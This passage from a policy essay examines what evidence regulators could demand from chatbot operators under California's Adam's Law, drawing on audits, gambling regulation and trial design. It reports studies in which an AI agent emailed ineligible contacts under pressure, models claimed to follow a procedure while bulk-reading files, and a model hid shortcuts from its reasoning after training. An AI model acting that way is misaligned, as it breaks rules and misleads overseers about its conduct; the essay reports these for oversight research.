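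A hash chain shows that the entries have not changed since the deposit, but not that they were true when the software wrote them or that every event was logged. Neither SB 243 nor Adam's Law requires a hash chain.

### Accurate records of failure

Even a log with all these properties does not make a product safer. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, September 2026) studied AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, and included record-keeping among its safeguards. An agent at a simulated Hong Kong asset manager had the routine job of emailing quarterly updates to existing clients who counted as professional investors and had consented to marketing. In the main test, 14 of 415 contacts qualified. A simulated manager then sent up to six messages complaining that the agent had reached too few people, but never told it to break a rule.

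The agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when its instructions stated the three conditions. (The paper's abstract gives 2, the figure for a milder test with three complaints.) When the instructions only told it to help with client communications and reporting, it emailed ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs, and in one of those runs it emailed 220 people.

Voroshilov then added four controls to the vague version, and the unlawful emails stopped in every run. Three act on the agent by stating its purpose, limiting which contacts it can retrieve and checking each email before it goes out. The fourth is a ledger of what the agent was authorised to do and what it did. Voroshilov reports that the ledger doesn't change behaviour and had no effect on any measured outcome.

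The experiment supports that claim only indirectly. Every version with controls included the ledger, and no version had the ledger alone, so the ledger's separate effect is unknown. The claim is still plausible, because a record that nobody consults during the task gives the agent nothing to respond to. A chatbot's safety log has the same limitation unless someone at the company reads it and changes the product.

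The ledger would still have been useful as evidence. Each email looked correct, so a compliance officer who read them one at a time would have found no problem. The search history was more revealing because, even with the conditions stated, the agent looked up ineligible people in all 15 runs but emailed them in only 4. A chatbot operator could similarly record near misses by keeping the scores of conversations that fell just below its trigger's threshold.

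The study covers one simulated firm and mostly one model, and Voroshilov, who scored the breaches, has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance. The paper discloses its own record-keeping mistakes. An early summary table left out one kind of breach, so a problem that occurred in 17 of 20 runs showed up as zeros. An early count treated emails that the controls had blocked as sent, which reversed one of the results. Both errors were made in turning log entries into totals, which every operator in California will have to do for its annual report.

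It also matters which part of a system writes the record. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, asked six AI models to read 50 files one at a time. In the basic version of the task, no model followed the procedure in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to it in all ten of its sessions, then read the files in bulk every time. Nine people who saw only the models' written answers could not tell which sessions had followed the instructions. The set they judged included 15 that had, and the majority recognised none of them. Software that scored the log of the models' actions was right at least 95% of the time.

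In separate tasks, the models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time but followed an instruction to find and mask personal data before analysing a file only 4% of the time. An inspector who checked only for written reasons would have found few problems.

Shin blames training that rewards helpful-looking text and ignores procedure. This explanation fits the pattern, but the experiments did not vary the training in a way that could confirm it. The models are also several generations old, and four of the six complied at least 90% of the time when the instruction explicitly forbade bulk reading, so these rates are a poor guide to current products. Even as models change, a chatbot's own summary of how it helped a user should remain much weaker evidence than an automatic log entry.

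### Records that improve when conduct does not

AI developers can damage a record without meaning to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts applied by mistake to a model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts much less openly, but took more of them without mentioning them. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model's conduct had improved.

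People also adjust records when they have a stake in what the records show. American nursing homes receive public star ratings based partly on how many nurses and aides they employ. Until 2018, the federal government calculated this part of the rating from the homes' own reports of their staffing in the two weeks before an annual inspection. It then switched to payroll records. In July 2018, Jordan Rau of Kaiser Health News reported in *The New York Times* that seven in ten of more than 14,000 homes had lower staffing under the new method, with an average decrease of 12%.

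Some of that gap may have an innocent explanation, since payroll records can miss unpaid overtime by salaried staff. Some of the old figures may also have been accurate but unrepresentative. In a 2019 *Health Affairs* study of the payroll data, Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski found that staffing rose around inspections and fell afterwards. A chatbot operator could similarly lower its trigger's threshold for the month before an audit, and every entry in that month's log would still be accurate.

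Payroll records are more reliable partly because they are also used for wages and taxes. A nursing home that added imaginary nurses to its payroll would have to account for both, whereas adding them to a form cost nothing.

Hiring an outsider to take the measurements does not remove the problem if the company chooses and pays the outsider. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must have private auditors measure their pollution and send the results to the state regulator. Each plant used to hire its own auditor, who could expect to lose business by reporting too many violations. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

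About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their reports matched the repeat readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but 59% exceeded it in repeat readings. Many of the false reports gave emissions just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

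The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat readings together, so it cannot show which mattered most. But unlike the studies of Responsible Care and surgical checklists, it provides randomised evidence that honest measurement can itself reduce harm. The plants had a reason to respond because Gujarat's regulator could close the worst offenders. Where nobody acts on the reports, more truthful auditors might make them more accurate without reducing pollution.

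### The audit in Adam's Law

Governor Newsom signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026. From July 2027, chatbot operators that admit children must by default switch off long-term memory and push notifications and limit each session to one hour. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be conscious or discouraging breaks. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

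An independent auditor then reports whether the operator has "established and adhered to policies and practices" to comply. The first audit of an existing chatbot is due by 1 January 2029, and later ones follow every two years. The operator also needs an audit before releasing a substantial update if its own risk assessment shows a greater risk to children.

This is mostly a process audit. The statute defines it as an assessment of internal controls, processes and systems, and entitles the auditor to the necessary documentation. The statute does not mention testing the live product. To protect trade secrets or users' privacy, the operator may require the auditor to read the documents on the operator's premises and may restrict note-taking.

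The report must also document tests of whether the operator's protections work. This weakens what Garrett and Mitchell called the compliance trap, because an operator that avoided testing would have nothing to put in that section. But the law does not set a minimum standard for the tests. An operator could try its trigger on a few hundred explicit messages, score 99% and learn nothing about users who write as indirectly as Dana. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told CIO Dive that safety audits are most effective when there is a standard or a defined set of expectations.

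Few people will see the full report. The operator writes a summary for the Attorney General, and an officer of the operator must attest that the summary is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. The operator also publishes a "high-level summary" on its website. The Attorney General can obtain the full report only "for cause", and the operator may redact trade secrets and private information. Cause would have to come from outside the report, for example from a lawsuit, a journalist or the public complaints channel that the Attorney General must open by January 2028.

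A reviewer's judgement can depend on access to the full evidence. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But it also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public document, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

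Penalties for breaking Adam's Law are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. It is unclear how a court would count the children affected by a late or careless audit. Families can sue over harm caused by violations of most of the child protections, but not over violations of the audit requirement.

Until 2032, the audit rules exempt any operator with less than $500 million in gross revenue the previous year. This probably excludes most specialist companion apps, including some with the most attached users. The rules could still cover large general assistants that count as companion chatbots.

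The exemption does not cover the law's usability tests, which may be its most useful source of evidence about users. By January 2028, and every two years after that, an operator that admits children must test its interface with representative samples of children and parents to check that they can find and use the safety features. Under the law, disclosures for children should also be "reasonably calculated to be noticed and understood". A good test could show whether a teenager notices a crisis referral at all, which no safety log records. However, the operator only has to document its design decisions about the safety features and does not have to publish the test results.

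### What the legislature removed

The bill was much stronger in June. *SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes a version with annual audits under rules written by the Attorney General.

| Subject | Bill in June 2026 | Law signed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of audits | Every year | Every two years, and before some updates |
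| Rules for audits | Regulations from the Attorney General | No such regulations required |
| Full audit report | Goes to the Attorney General | Attorney General can obtain it for cause |
| Researchers | Access to anonymised, aggregated audit data | No access |
| Information for the public | Annual report by the Attorney General | Operator's own high-level summary |
| Risk assessment | Considers data from actual use | Summarises evaluations of each harm |
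| Incident reports to operators | Third parties can submit and read them | Third parties can submit them |
| Usability tests | Every year | Every two years |

Industry groups had complained about prescriptive and burdensome obligations, and one argued that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups. The revenue exemption addresses the complaint about startups. The case for auditing every two years is also reasonable, since a thorough audit every second year could be more useful than a hurried one every year.

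The loss of researcher access is harder to defend. The final law justifies confidentiality as protection for companies' proprietary information, but anonymised and aggregated data would reveal much less of it than a full report. The best objection to sharing such data is that only a handful of companies may exceed the revenue threshold, so outsiders might work out which figures belong to which company. The Attorney General could have reduced that risk by approving each researcher and requiring confidentiality, as the June bill allowed for the audit reports.

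Removing data on actual use from the risk assessment may matter even more. An operator can now base the assessment on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, as long as it explains why it relied only on public ones. Benchmarks measure how a chatbot responds to scripts, so an assessment based on them alone leaves out what happened to the children who used it.

### Who may carry out the audit

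Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors. That bill became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Ordinary California statutes take effect on the following 1 January, so AB 1405 should meet the deadline in Adam's Law and bring the second version into force.

The shorter second version omits the rule that the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury, the ban on making the auditor's pay depend on the results, and the requirement that the report describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest.

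AB 1405 fills many of these gaps with standards for every registered AI auditor. Auditors must not have an interest that would reasonably impair their independence, which should rule out most payments tied to a good result. They also cannot evaluate systems they helped build. Their reports must explain the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in access or evidence. That last rule could be valuable because it gives an auditor who received only documents a reason to say so in the report.

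An earlier draft of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired soon afterwards still has a reason to be lenient.

The standards apply to registered auditors, but the state will not start issuing registration numbers until 1 January 2029, which is also the deadline for the first audits of existing chatbots. An operator that commissions its audit in 2028 will probably have to use an unregistered auditor. The main safeguard in that first round will be the definition in Adam's Law, which calls for an "independent third-party auditor" but does not explain what "independent" means.

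Ramos reports in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that when Newsom signed AB 1405, its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said California could not expect industry "to simply grade its own homework". Operators will still choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's plants did before the experiment.

| Feature | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | California |
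|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The operator |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The operator |
| Does anyone repeat the auditor's measurements? | Not routinely | Yes, a random sample | Not required |
| Does the auditor earn more for accuracy? | No | Yes, in the second year | No |

California's auditors may prove more honest than Gujarat's. Many could come from accounting firms, which could lose their licences and which AB 1405 holds to their profession's existing independence standards. But Gujarat's auditors also needed official approval, and most of their readings were still wrong in the client's favour. The largest difference may be in what the auditors check. A second team can repeat a chimney reading and compare the numbers, but two honest auditors could disagree about whether a company adhered to a policy.

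### A warning from New York City

New York City has required audits of AI hiring tools since July 2023, and its experience suggests that many companies may not produce a record at all. Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers to choose candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the results are public. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race and gender category:

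impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The public can understand this result, and in that respect the city's law is better than Adam's Law. But the city's law does not require the employer to stop using a tool with a low ratio. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

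Few audits appeared under the law. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the first six months and notes that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to candidates from 13.

Wright and colleagues chose the title because an employer that hasn't published an audit may still be obeying the law. An outsider can't tell whether the employer doesn't use such a tool, has concluded that a manager's involvement puts the tool outside the definition, or received a bad result and decided not to publish it.

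The city's enforcement agency did little to tell them apart. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found 17 potential cases that the agency had missed. If all 17 were real violations, the agency had caught about 6%.

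According to the comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. In other words, it was checking companies that had produced records and had no good way to find the rest. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised improvements.

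Operators in California will similarly decide whether Adam's Law covers them, based on whether their product is a companion chatbot, whether it admits children and whether their revenue exceeds the threshold. The Attorney General will have an easier job than the city did, because anyone can open an account with a public chatbot, whereas an employer can hide its hiring software. The office could list the large chatbots that accept teenagers and ask each operator for its audit summary. The failures in New York came to light because a second public body repeated the agency's checks, but Adam's Law does not provide for anyone to repeat the Attorney General's.

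## What further evidence regulators could demand

An audit summary shows that an operator was audited, but not whether its users are safer. To find out, a regulator could ask for seven further kinds of evidence, listed here roughly in the order of the steps from a risky conversation to an averted harm.

| Evidence | What it would establish | How an operator could game it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
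| Totals of users and conversations | How common referrals are | Pad the totals with trivial sessions | Almost nothing |
| Sampled estimate of missed cases | What share of risky conversations the trigger catches | Define risk narrowly or choose lenient readers | Hundreds of hours of clinicians' time |
| Unannounced test conversations | How the live product responds to known signs of distress | Recognise the testers or learn the scripts | Dozens of hours |
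| Record of every threshold or definition change | Whether a count moved because the software changed | Leave out changes to the underlying model | Little, if software writes the record |
| Follow-up after a trigger | Whether users noticed the referral and acted | Survey only users who come back | Moderate |
| Investigation of serious incidents | How protection failed in one case | Define "serious" narrowly | High for each case |
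| Outcome data from crisis lines, hospitals or death registers | Whether users fared better | Choose which accounts to link | High, mostly to set up |

### Evidence about detection and response

Every other figure depends on the totals, which the operator already has, so the main difficulty is agreeing on definitions. An operator that starts a new "conversation" after every ten minutes of silence will report more conversations, and so a lower referral rate, than one that does not. Regulators could limit this by also asking how many people used the product and how many of them received a referral. SB 243 restricts California's annual report to three items, so the legislature would have to amend the law first.

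The main cost of estimating missed cases is paying clinicians to read conversations. At five minutes each, 10,000 unflagged conversations would take about 830 hours, or $50,000 at an assumed $60 an hour. To discourage lenient reading, a regulator could mix in conversations that its own clinicians had already judged. Garrett and Mitchell describe how Wachovia, which had to look for signs of money laundering, set its software to produce fewer than 100 alerts a month because it lacked the staff to review more. An inspector who looked only at how the bank handled its alerts could have missed this. A chatbot operator with a small review team has the same reason to raise its threshold for flagging conversations.

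Test conversations don't require access to users' private messages, but they should run on the product that people use. Nepal and colleagues got a referral in every conversation they ran through a programming interface. In October 2026 the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). The two tests were not designed for comparison, so they don't prove that the app was worse than the model behind it, but they suggest that a good result through the interface is not enough to show that the app works well.

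Even a fairly small number of tests is useful. If a chatbot fails in 5% of a certain kind of conversation, 59 tests of that kind give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If 300 tests produce no failures, the failure rate for conversations like those in the test scripts is probably below 1%. At 15 minutes each, 300 tests take 75 hours.

An operator could spot the testers, perhaps because their accounts are new, and treat them more carefully. When the Houston Forensic Science Center slipped fake cases into its analysts' work, some analysts could similarly recognize them. Garrett and Mitchell report that the laboratory gave a coffee-shop gift card to any analyst who identified a fake, while an analyst who guessed wrong paid the chief executive a dollar. The laboratory soon learned how analysts were recognizing the fakes.

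Records of changes take little effort to keep if software produces them. In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) propose a standard file format in which every numerical threshold comes with a written justification, though a justification can be boilerplate. They tried the format on a credit-scoring model and a medical imaging system. Their software covers checks before release but not changes afterwards.

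A more useful requirement would be an overlap month, in which the operator runs the old and new triggers on the same conversations. Suppose the old trigger flags 5,000 conversations in June and the new one flags 8,000. If the new trigger then flags 8,800 in July, the published count would rise 76%, from 5,000 to 8,800, but the rise measured by the new trigger alone is about 10%.

### Evidence about what users did next

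Interest in a crisis service can be a poor predictor of whether people use it. In Coppersmith and colleagues' study of ResourceBot, an automated tool that encourages people to use such services, participants chose a crisis resource to look at 199 times. They reported using one only three times in the daily surveys and never in the follow-up survey. In the follow-up, the most common reasons for not using one were that participants did not think it would help (46% of responses) and that they had handled the problem alone (42%).

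An operator could ask the same questions the day after a referral, but the result would depend heavily on who replied. Suppose 1,000 users receive the survey and 200 answer, 20 of whom contacted a crisis service. The operator could announce a rate of 10%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 82%, depending on what the other 800 did. The operator therefore has to report the response rate next to the result.

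A follow-up survey should ask users whether they felt safer as well as whom they called, because they can have a good outcome without contacting a service. One respondent in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) was frustrated that an AI mostly kept telling them to call a helpline, and went to sleep without ever calling. Of all respondents, 16% said they went to sleep after turning to an AI in a crisis, which the paper treats as a sign that the immediate danger had eased.

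Some services record how fast they respond but not what happens to users afterwards. In *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support*, moderators took an average of 245 seconds to share crisis resources after their last assessment question. The researchers did not track the emotional state of users whom moderators referred elsewhere. Oduro wants operators to report time to handoff, false positives and missed cases. Response time is useful to know, but part of the delay in this study came from moderators who kept talking to the user, which may have been good care.

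An incident investigation explains a single failure. An investigator would read the whole conversation, the trigger's score for each message and the record of what staff did, and might learn why a photograph scored 0% for self-harm risk. But regulators could not use investigations to rank operators by number of deaths. At the American suicide rate, an operator with 10 million typical American users would expect about 1,400 suicides among them each year even if its chatbot had no effect. The operator would also hear about few of these deaths unless families and coroners had a way to report them.

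Outcome data from other organisations are the hardest to manipulate. An operator could give each version of its referral a separate link or telephone extension, and the crisis service could count the contacts from each without identifying callers. Van der Burgt and colleagues could have used something like this in their Dutch helpline trial, where they could count clicks but not tell who made contact later.

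Counting deaths and hospital visits requires linking users' accounts to medical records. A trusted body could do the matching and return only group totals. Many users give false names, so the matching would miss some cases, but it should miss them equally often in two groups formed at random.

### Three ways to compare

Outcome data mean little without a comparison, as a trial by Norsk Tipping, Norway's state gambling company, shows. The company randomly assigned heavy gamblers to receive a phone call, a letter or no contact, with 1,003 people in each group. According to *Reaching Out to Big Losers*, their expected losses over the next year fell by 30% after a call, 13% after a letter and 7% with no contact. Without the third group, the company could have credited its letter with a 13% fall, more than half of which would have happened anyway. (The published curves cover only 596 people in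 each group, those whom the company treated as planned, so an attempt to call everyone might achieve less.)

A chatbot operator could run a similar experiment with two versions of a crisis message:

1. The operator tells the regulator in advance which versions it will compare, which outcome it will measure and how many users it will include.
2. Its software assigns each user to a version at random and keeps them on it.
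3. A crisis service counts the contacts that arrive through each version's link.
4. The operator compares everyone in one group with everyone in the other, including people who ignored the message.

The last step matters because people who read a message to the end probably differ from those who dismiss it. If the experiment changes the trigger as well as the message, the comparison has to cover all users in each group, flagged or not. A more sensitive trigger would add people with milder distress to the flagged group and make its average outcome look better.

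A staggered rollout suits an improvement the operator intends to give everyone. The operator divides its users into, say, four groups and introduces the change to one group a month, in random order. Users still waiting serve as the comparison group, and nobody waits longer than three months. This works only if the effect appears quickly, and the analysis must account for anything else that changes from month to month.

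Assigning individual users is much more efficient than assigning whole regions, because people in one region share schools, news and local services. If just 1% of the variation in an outcome lies between regions, 10,000 users in ten regions provide about as much information as 910 users assigned individually.

When a law or a breakdown forces a change, researchers can compare outcomes before and after it. Adam's Law will impose a default one-hour session limit on children in California in July 2027. Suppose the share of teenage users there who report severe distress then falls from 8% to 6%, while it falls from 8% to 7% in states without the limit. About one point of California's two-point fall would probably have happened anyway. The operator did not choose the date, so it could not have picked a moment when distress was unusually high and likely to fall. But other events could affect California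 alone, and researchers would lose the comparison if the operator introduced the limit nationwide.

Matching users after the fact is a weaker substitute. The Dutch lottery company Nederlandse Loterij contacted 2,576 customers who showed signs of problem gambling. *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator* matched 62% of them to similar customers whom the company had not contacted. The unmatched customers had staked and deposited more money, so the comparison left out some of the people it most needed to cover. A chatbot operator would probably have the same difficulty matching its most distressed users.

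### How many users a comparison needs

Researchers usually plan an experiment to have 80% power and 5% significance. It then has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. For two groups of equal size, the number of users needed in each is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates of the outcome in the two groups, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance. Detecting a rise in crisis-service contact from 4% to 6% requires 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0564) ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,860 users per group. The rates in the table are invented.

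| Outcome | Rate in first group | Rate in second group | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with a crisis service | 4% | 6% | 1,860 |
| Contact with a crisis service | 4% | 5% | 6,740 |
| Deaths among users the trigger has flagged | 200 per 100,000 | 160 per 100,000 | 176,000 |
| Deaths among all users | 10 per 100,000 | 8 per 100,000 | 3.5 million |

Detecting an effect half as large takes nearly four times as many users. Both rows on deaths are based on a fall of one-fifth, but an experiment covering only people at high risk needs about one-twentieth as many participants. The Dutch helpline trial, which 772 people completed, could reliably detect only a difference of about ten percentage points. Its result rules out a large benefit from the tailored message but not a small one.

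All 1,860 users in each group must have received a referral. If 0.15% of weekly users qualify, in line with OpenAI's estimate, an operator with 100,000 weekly users would see 150 such people a week and need 25 weeks to enrol 3,720 across both groups, or longer if many of them were repeat users. An operator with 10,000 weekly users would need almost five years.

Asking a small operator to run its own outcome trial therefore makes little sense. Such an operator can supply totals, records of changes and access for testers, and several small operators could test the same two messages and pool the results. Garrett and Mitchell propose a similar arrangement, in which companies facing the same rules share evidence about what works. An operator with hundreds of thousands of weekly users can reasonably measure on its own whether users contact crisis services. Only the few largest operators could study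 deaths, and even they would do better to start with users at high risk.

An operator could also game its experiments. It could run a very small trial, which would usually find no significant harm even if there was some. Or it could run many trials and publish only the favorable results. If it ran 20 trials of useless messages, it would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant improvement. Telling the regulator about every trial in advance would prevent both tricks.

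### Britain's Gambling Commission

Britain already makes online gambling operators show what their interventions achieve. Operators must look for signs of harm, such as heavy spending or long sessions, and act when they find them. Under the Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022), they must also check whether each intervention changed the customer's behaviour, and do more if it did not. They must evaluate their overall approach, "for example by trialling and measuring impact", and be able to show the regulator the results. The guidance treats a reduction in signs of harm as the key measure. It also recommends following up a sample of customers with a questionnaire about problem gambling.

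The rules also require gambling operators to contact a share of customers at least equal to the problem gambling rate for their products, which comes from a national health survey. The Gambling Commission's consultation response, *Remote customer interaction*, calls a lower number "manifestly a failure".

A similar minimum would make chatbot referral counts more informative. Suppose an independent survey found that 0.1% of a product's users expressed suicidal thoughts to it each week. An operator with a million weekly users and 50 referrals a week would have to explain why it had not made about 1,000. But operators could reach the minimum with false flags, so the rule would identify only those that detect far too few cases.

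The Gambling Commission has penalised operators whose messages had no effect. AG Communications sent customers repeated emails that did not change their spending or night-time play, and the Commission faulted it for not taking stronger action. One customer who had played for more than three hours at a time and lost about £4,500 in two weeks received two generic emails and a phone call that did not address the losses or the long sessions. AG Communications paid £1.4 million for these and other failings. Football Pools paid £375,000 in a case where some triggers were too high and it had too little evidence of evaluation, according to the Commission's *Football Pools Limited Public Statement* (2025). The Commission also faulted ProgressPlay for lacking effective ways to assess the impact of its interactions, as CMS's *Gambling operators hit by flurry of Gambling Commission regulatory action*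 reports.

An operator that sends a suicidal user the same referral a hundred times would have trouble complying with rules like these, but it would get credit for every referral under a rule that only counted messages.

But breaches remain common. In October 2025, the Gambling Commission's *£10m fine for online operator Platinum Gaming Limited* announced a penalty for a company whose system had failed to identify an at-risk player. Two months later, four companies trading as Paddy Power and Betfair agreed to pay £2 million over their interactions with customers, according to CMS's *Paddy Power Betfair to pay £2m following social responsibility failings*. FTI Consulting's *Gambling Compliance in 2026* reports that one in four firms fell short of a "good" or "satisfactory" rating, and that the Commission's compliance actions rose from 4,200 to 9,700 in a year. More checks will find more breaches,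 so these numbers cannot show whether conduct is getting better or worse.

The cases prove that a regulator can detect and punish a failure to evaluate, but not that gamblers suffer less harm as a result. The rules also let operators choose how to evaluate themselves. An operator that compares customers before and after an email will count some improvement that would have happened anyway. In Norsk Tipping's case, the group that received no contact also improved.

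### Audits and data access in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act relies more on outsiders. It applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess systemic risks, including serious harm to people's mental well-being, and pay for an independent audit every year. They must also give researchers access to data. Since October 2025, vetted researchers can request non-public data through a national regulator. Under a similar rule for chatbots, a university team could make its own estimate of how many cases were missed.

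The results so far are mixed. Platforms choose and pay their own auditors, as operators will in California, and regulators have had to enforce researchers' access to data. In December 2025, more than two years after the rules began to apply to X (formerly Twitter), the European Commission fined the company €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted public data. The law has given outsiders a right they can enforce, though slowly, but there is little evidence yet on whether the law has reduced harm.

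### Private conversations and comparison groups

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and many would be horrified if a stranger read them. Most of the evidence in the first table can be gathered without reading users' conversations, but estimating missed cases requires it. Removing names only partly protects privacy, since a message about a sister taking the cat could identify Dana, the invented user, to anyone who knows her. Asking for consent would protect privacy better, but people who agree may differ from those who refuse. The most defensible approach is to read only as many conversations as the estimate requires, on secure premises, and to use test conversations for everything they can establish.

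None of the experimental designs here requires leaving half the users without a safeguard, which is the usual ethical objection to experiments. California law requires operators to give every suicidal user a referral, so a lawful trial there would compare two referrals. In the Dutch helpline trial, everyone received advice, a medical ethics committee reviewed the plan, and people who already seemed likely to contact the helpline went straight to its contact details instead of entering the trial.

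A trial that compares two versions of a chatbot may give some users the worse one. That is acceptable only while nobody knows which version is better and someone independent can stop the trial early. Nobody yet knows how persistently a chatbot should recommend help. Newer chatbots are less persistent, so operators are already changing this behavior, but without a comparison group to measure whether the change harms users.

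### Compelled speech after *X Corp. v. Bonta*

In the United States, a law that makes a company publish information regulates its speech. California's AB 587 required social media companies with at least $100 million in yearly revenue to report twice a year whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how much content they had flagged in each. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment. It did not decide whether the state could require companies to disclose their terms of service or describe how they enforce them.

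California had argued that the law was only a transparency measure. The court asked, "transparency into what?", in a passage quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. People disagree about which posts are hate speech, and the state was making companies reveal their own judgements.

The Ninth Circuit mentioned less burdensome options, such as having the company disclose a sample of removed posts without explaining why it removed them. Eric Goldman's blog post *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024) objects that a legislature could not safely rely on these options because the court admitted they might be unconstitutional too.

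Much depends on which test a court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

- **Strict scrutiny** requires a law narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive it. The court applied it in *X Corp.*
- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech and asks whether the law is more extensive than necessary.
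- **The *Zauderer* test** is the most lenient. It covers commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial.

The "uncontroversial" requirement has become harder to satisfy. Courts have struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. A law requiring operators to state that their chatbots increase the risk of suicide could fail for the same reason. The Ninth Circuit also blocked a law requiring online services to give their opinion of the risks their products posed to children.

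Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about a product, not judgements. By that standard, a demand for user totals, dates of threshold changes or results of a specified test should be easier to defend than a demand for a company's opinion of its own safety. It is less clear whether regulators could defend a demand for an estimate of missed cases, because someone has to define a risky conversation. If the state defines it, the state may be imposing its own view of a contested question, and if each operator chooses a definition, nobody can compare the results. Test conversations run by a public body and contact counts from a crisis line largely avoid the problem, since neither requires the operator to say anything.

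The law on mandatory AI disclosures is still unsettled. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech but warned that the challenger, xAI, could still win. California was defending the ruling on appeal in July, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

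### Small firms and the fear of finding harm

Reporting costs fall hardest on small companies, but exempting them all would leave some of the most attached users with the least protection. Dividing the work according to sample size would probably be better. Small operators would supply the records that are cheap to produce, a public body would pay for the 75 hours of testing, and only operators with enough users for a meaningful result would have to run their own trials.

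The hardest objection to demanding more evidence is the compliance trap, in which a company avoids looking for harm because a court could use what it finds. To remove this fear, Garrett and Mitchell propose requiring companies to test whether their compliance programmes work and report the methods and results to the federal government. In exchange, the reports would stay confidential, and neither regulators nor private plaintiffs could use them against the company. A company could still face penalties for failing to file a report or for lying in one.

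Applying the bargain to chatbots would probably produce more testing, but it would have serious drawbacks. A regulator could learn that a trigger missed most suicidal teenagers and be unable to use the report to force a change. Families like the Raines would lose evidence about what the company knew. State legislatures also could not offer the full bargain, because a privilege under state law generally does not apply to federal claims in federal court.

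A narrower protection seems better. The law could shield the estimate for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, while the operator fixed the problem. It would not shield the underlying conversations or a decision to leave the problem unfixed. Under the Gambling Commission's approach, an operator that has not evaluated its interventions is already in breach, so avoiding the estimate would also carry a risk.

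### Two operators with the same count

Suppose two invented operators, Alder and Birch, each report 12,000 referrals for the year. A regulator then asks both for more.

| Evidence | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Delivery rate | 99% | 99% |
| Conversations | 4 million | 40 million |
| Flags that clinicians judged correct | 50% | No sample |
| Estimated missed cases | 2,000 | No estimate |
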